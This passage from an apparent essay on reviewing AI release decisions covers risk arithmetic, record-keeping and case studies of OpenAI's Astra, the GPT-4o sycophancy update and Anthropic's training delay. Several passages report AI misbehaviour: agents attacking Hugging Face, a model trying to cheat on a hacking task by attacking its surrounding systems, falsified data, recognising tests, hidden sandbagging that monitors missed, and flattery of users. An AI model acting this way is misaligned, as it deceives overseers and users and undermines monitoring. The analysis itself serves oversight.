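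The correction matters for less extreme figures too. Suppose the developer in the invented example claims a risk of 0.0002 catastrophes a year, exactly the limit. The reviewer sees a 5 percent chance that the developer's argument fails, in which case the safeguards let through 2 percent of attempts and the risk is 0.01 a year. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00069 a year, about 3.5 times the limit. Even if the developer claimed no risk, the total would still be 0.0005, or 2.5 times the limit.

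A 5 percent chance of a flaw is probably generous to the developer. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying, and those researchers, unlike a developer, weren't waiting to sell a product. Anthropic had to correct one of its February 2026 ratings within six months, after it found that its filters had been off for 50,000 contractors. If the chance of a flaw in the invented example is 20 percent, the total risk is about 0.0022 a year, 11 times the limit.

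Such flaws can go unnoticed in expert safety reports for years. Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on a new particle collider, some people feared it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A key part of the safety report put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, more than a million times the claimed risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the flaw did no harm, but the people running the collider had not known that.

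An unknown flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, but only slightly lower if the estimate is already tiny. In the invented example, the estimate can be at most 0.0002 too high but could easily be 0.01 too low.

Another objection is that some doubt always remains, so the rule would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have a 5 percent chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent, and the allowance in the example drops from 0.0005 to 0.000025 a year. Making the second argument independent is hard, because two teams at the same company may share a mistaken belief about which filters are on.

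The figures in the formula will be rough guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger launch with the risks of AI, points out that rough probabilities are unavoidable when a choice must be made, because doing nothing is also a choice. A reviewer who guesses 5 percent does better than one who accepts the developer's figure as it stands, which amounts to guessing zero.

### Four possible answers

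A reviewer can accept the risk, accept it with conditions, ask for more evidence, or refuse.

Accepting the risk without conditions is right when the risk estimate stays below the limit, even after allowing for a flaw in the assessment, and no easily added safeguard is missing. This gives people the benefits immediately, which for a model like Astra include helping defenders find security holes before attackers do.

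Acceptance with conditions works best when the conditions would lower the risk even if the developer's argument is wrong. In the invented example, vetting users so that only a tenth as many attackers can try divides both parts of the sum by ten. The total drops from 0.00069 to 0.000069 a year, about a third of the limit, and the reviewer doesn't need to know whether the filters work as claimed. Requiring the filters to stay on adds much less, because the developer already assumed this in the estimate.

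Asking for more evidence makes sense if the evidence could change the decision, and getting it can take surprisingly few trials. The developer in the example would need 7,500 trials without a bypass to show a bypass rate of 0.04 percent. But the reviewer's main worry is that the true rate is 2 percent, and 150 trials without a bypass would reduce the chance of that from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent, provided the testers are as skilled as real attackers. Before the trials, the reviewer should write down which results would lead to approval and which to refusal. They should also ask who is using the model in the meantime, because a company waiting for evidence before a public release may already be running the model on its own systems.

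Refusing release is right when the estimated risk is above the limit and no available condition would bring it below, or when the harm would be irreversible. Refusal means losing the model's benefits, and a rival may release a similar model anyway. A company can reverse a refusal later, but it can't recall an attack tool that someone has already built with its model. OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

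### What to write down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, concluded that the companies keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions. A written record doesn't remove that discretion, but it lets someone else judge later how the company used it. Besides the name of the person who signed, it should contain:

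- **The limit**, in the wording that applied on the day, so that nobody can defend the decision later by quoting a looser version.
- **The evidence**, with the version of the model and safeguards that each result belongs to, and the allowance for a flawed argument.
- **Dissent**, in the dissenters' own words and with a reply. Challenger's top launch officials never heard that the engineers had objected.
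- **Conditions**, each with a named person who checks that it still holds.
- **An expiry date**, after which the approval lapses unless someone renews it.
- **The events that reopen the decision** before that date.

A short approval makes people look at the evidence again, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Three months at 0.00069 a year comes to about 0.00017, which looks acceptable next to a yearly limit of 0.0002. But a reviewer who made this comparison every three months would approve the model four times a year and accept the full 0.00069. The FAA accepted risk in this way when it let the 737 MAX fly until an expected software fix, so the record has to include the months of exposure along with the yearly rate.

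### OpenAI's decision on Astra

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring all of Astra's use of software tools, which it had previously required only during training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity that triggered it.

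The company had a recent reason to react quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that it had not learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. On 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, the company restarted the large training run it had paused after the attack.

OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient, although a new round of test attacks on them was still under way. By the time the model came out two days later, OpenAI had found further ways to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. The company had added protections against them and was still testing those protections.

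OpenAI was cautious in classifying Astra's hacking ability. Irregular, the outside security firm, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI relied on its own experts' tests, in which the model did break into such targets, and chose the more restrictive classification. A company trying to avoid the expense of new safeguards could have cited Irregular's result instead.

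The decision about the safeguards is harder to assess. The most visible condition was the limit on who could use Astra's advanced hacking abilities. Unlike the vetting in the invented example, this limit depends on the safeguards themselves, because the public has the same model as the approved testers, and refusals and filters keep those abilities out of reach. On one set of requests for working demonstrations of security flaws, Astra completed 2.4 percent in its ordinary form and 92 percent for approved defenders, according to OpenAI. Anyone who gets past the safeguards also gets past the access limit, so the condition offers little protection if the argument about the safeguards is wrong.

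OpenAI's leadership made the decision on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the system card does not name the person responsible. Outsiders tested parts of the case:

- SecureBio, the nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests that it ought to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The four private firms that attacked the safeguards could see which layer had blocked each attempt. This made their search more thorough than an ordinary attacker's.
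- Apollo Research had three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

None of these checks covered the whole argument, which is in an internal report that OpenAI summarises for the public.

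Critics focused on a result that OpenAI presented as good news. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test that gave models a very hard hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Some critics found a perfect score more alarming than a low one, because a model that had learned to recognise traps would also score perfectly. Others replied that by this reasoning any result would count against the model.

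The reply is partly fair, and a model that never takes the bait is probably better than one that takes it half the time. But a rate of zero is weak evidence about how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a trap. In OpenAI's own tests, staff told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, and the monitors mostly missed it. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour. This also affects the finding that Astra is below the Critical level in biology, which depends partly on low test scores. However, Astra had been instructed to deceive in these tests, and OpenAI found no sign of a hidden code in its reasoning.

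On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The company deserves credit for dating and explaining the change. But the people who approved the release should have had that statement when they made their decision, and the public can't tell whether they did.

| Entry in the record | What OpenAI has made public about Astra |
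|---|---|
| Limit | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure |
| Evidence | A long system card, which summarises a private report |
| Dissent | The Safety Advisory Group's advice is private, so outsiders can't see whether anyone disagreed |
| Conditions | Advanced functions for approved users only, monitoring of tasks that use tools, and stricter refusals for suspicious accounts |
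| Expiry date | Neither launch post gives one |
| Events that reopen it | OpenAI will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it does not state |

The last entry is the easiest to improve. OpenAI already measures how often monitors catch its models misbehaving, so it could publish the level at which it would withdraw a model or hold back the next one.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

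In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good test results or uneasy experts over an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the company's decision to launch a model update. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that impression alone. It launched the update, completed the rollout on 25 April, and later described the decision to launch as "the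 wrong call".

The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and a flattering model would have passed the standard tests as easily as any other. Users may even have approved of the model because it flattered them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was checking the model with the same kind of signal that had helped cause the flattery.

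The testers' unease was the only evidence relevant to the problem, and even a vague warning can matter a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the good ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 25 percent, and tests that can't detect the fault don't lower it. Boisjoly was in a similar position before Challenger's launch, when he couldn't put a number on the effect of cold.

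Stopping an update whenever testers feel uneasy would also be a mistake. With the same figures, a company that did so would hold back three good updates for every bad one. The sensible response is to ask for more evidence, in this case from a few days of tests designed around what bothered the testers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the measurements look good, and to adding tests for flattery. The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that concerns from OpenAI's researchers now have more influence, although that model had also done badly on alignment tests.

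### Anthropic's decision to wait

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

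Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may greatly affect Anthropic's position but barely change when dangerous AI arrives, because its rivals are still working.

The value of the delay therefore depends largely on what Anthropic gets done during it. The six weeks will have been worthwhile if better security in January prevents the theft of a model, but the public will have gained very little if the company starts with much the same protections.

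The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches argues in *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders cannot tell which of these is happening, because they never saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The newsletter accepts that the company did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

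The criticism is right about what the public can see, but Anthropic could easily answer it. METR's staff now have access to the company similar to an employee's, so Anthropic could give them the list of improvements it wants to finish and let them report in January whether it has finished them. A list would also protect the decision from internal pressure. An approval should expire on a set date unless someone renews it, but a pause should end only when the company has met a stated condition. OpenAI's hold on its largest training run was closer to this because it ended when new security requirements were in place, though OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

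Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, with no set end date. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

In October, according to the newsletter, Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of its lead of several months. Investors didn't seem to mind the new delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

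### When to reopen the decision

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update quickly. Within two days of the full rollout, its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and on 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users could see the model's flattery and complained about it. But few people could notice the agents attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to find out. The decisions that most need reopening are often about failures that no customer will report, so the developer has to choose in advance what to watch for.

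The original estimate can supply the trigger for reopening the decision. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against the smaller, more common failures it predicts. In the invented example, the developer's claim implies 50 × 0.0004 = 0.02 successful bypasses a year, or one every 50 years. If the safeguards let through 2 percent of attempts, there will be about one a year. A single confirmed bypass in the first year should therefore raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the argument is wrong from 5 percent to about 63 percent. That raises the total risk to about 0.0064 a year, 32 times the limit, which is more than enough to stop the release while someone investigates.

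A year without a bypass is much weaker evidence. It lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 5 percent to about 2 percent and the total risk to about 0.0004 a year, which is still twice the limit. Even that small improvement depends on the developer being able to notice a bypass.

Changes to the product should also reopen the decision. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It described them as built on existing abilities, but an agent that runs continuously has more opportunities to cause harm unobserved than a model that answers questions. Whoever approved Astra on 3 September accepted the risk of a particular model with particular safeguards and uses, so somebody should sign again when the uses change.

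The people who signed the original approval are badly placed to decide whether to reopen it, because reopening it suggests that they were wrong. NASA's booster manager placed a constraint on shuttle launches himself and then waived it six times in a row. The record should therefore state that others can reopen the decision, including the safety staff who wrote the dissent and any outside reviewer. If they do, the release should stop until someone who did not sign the approval has answered their objections.
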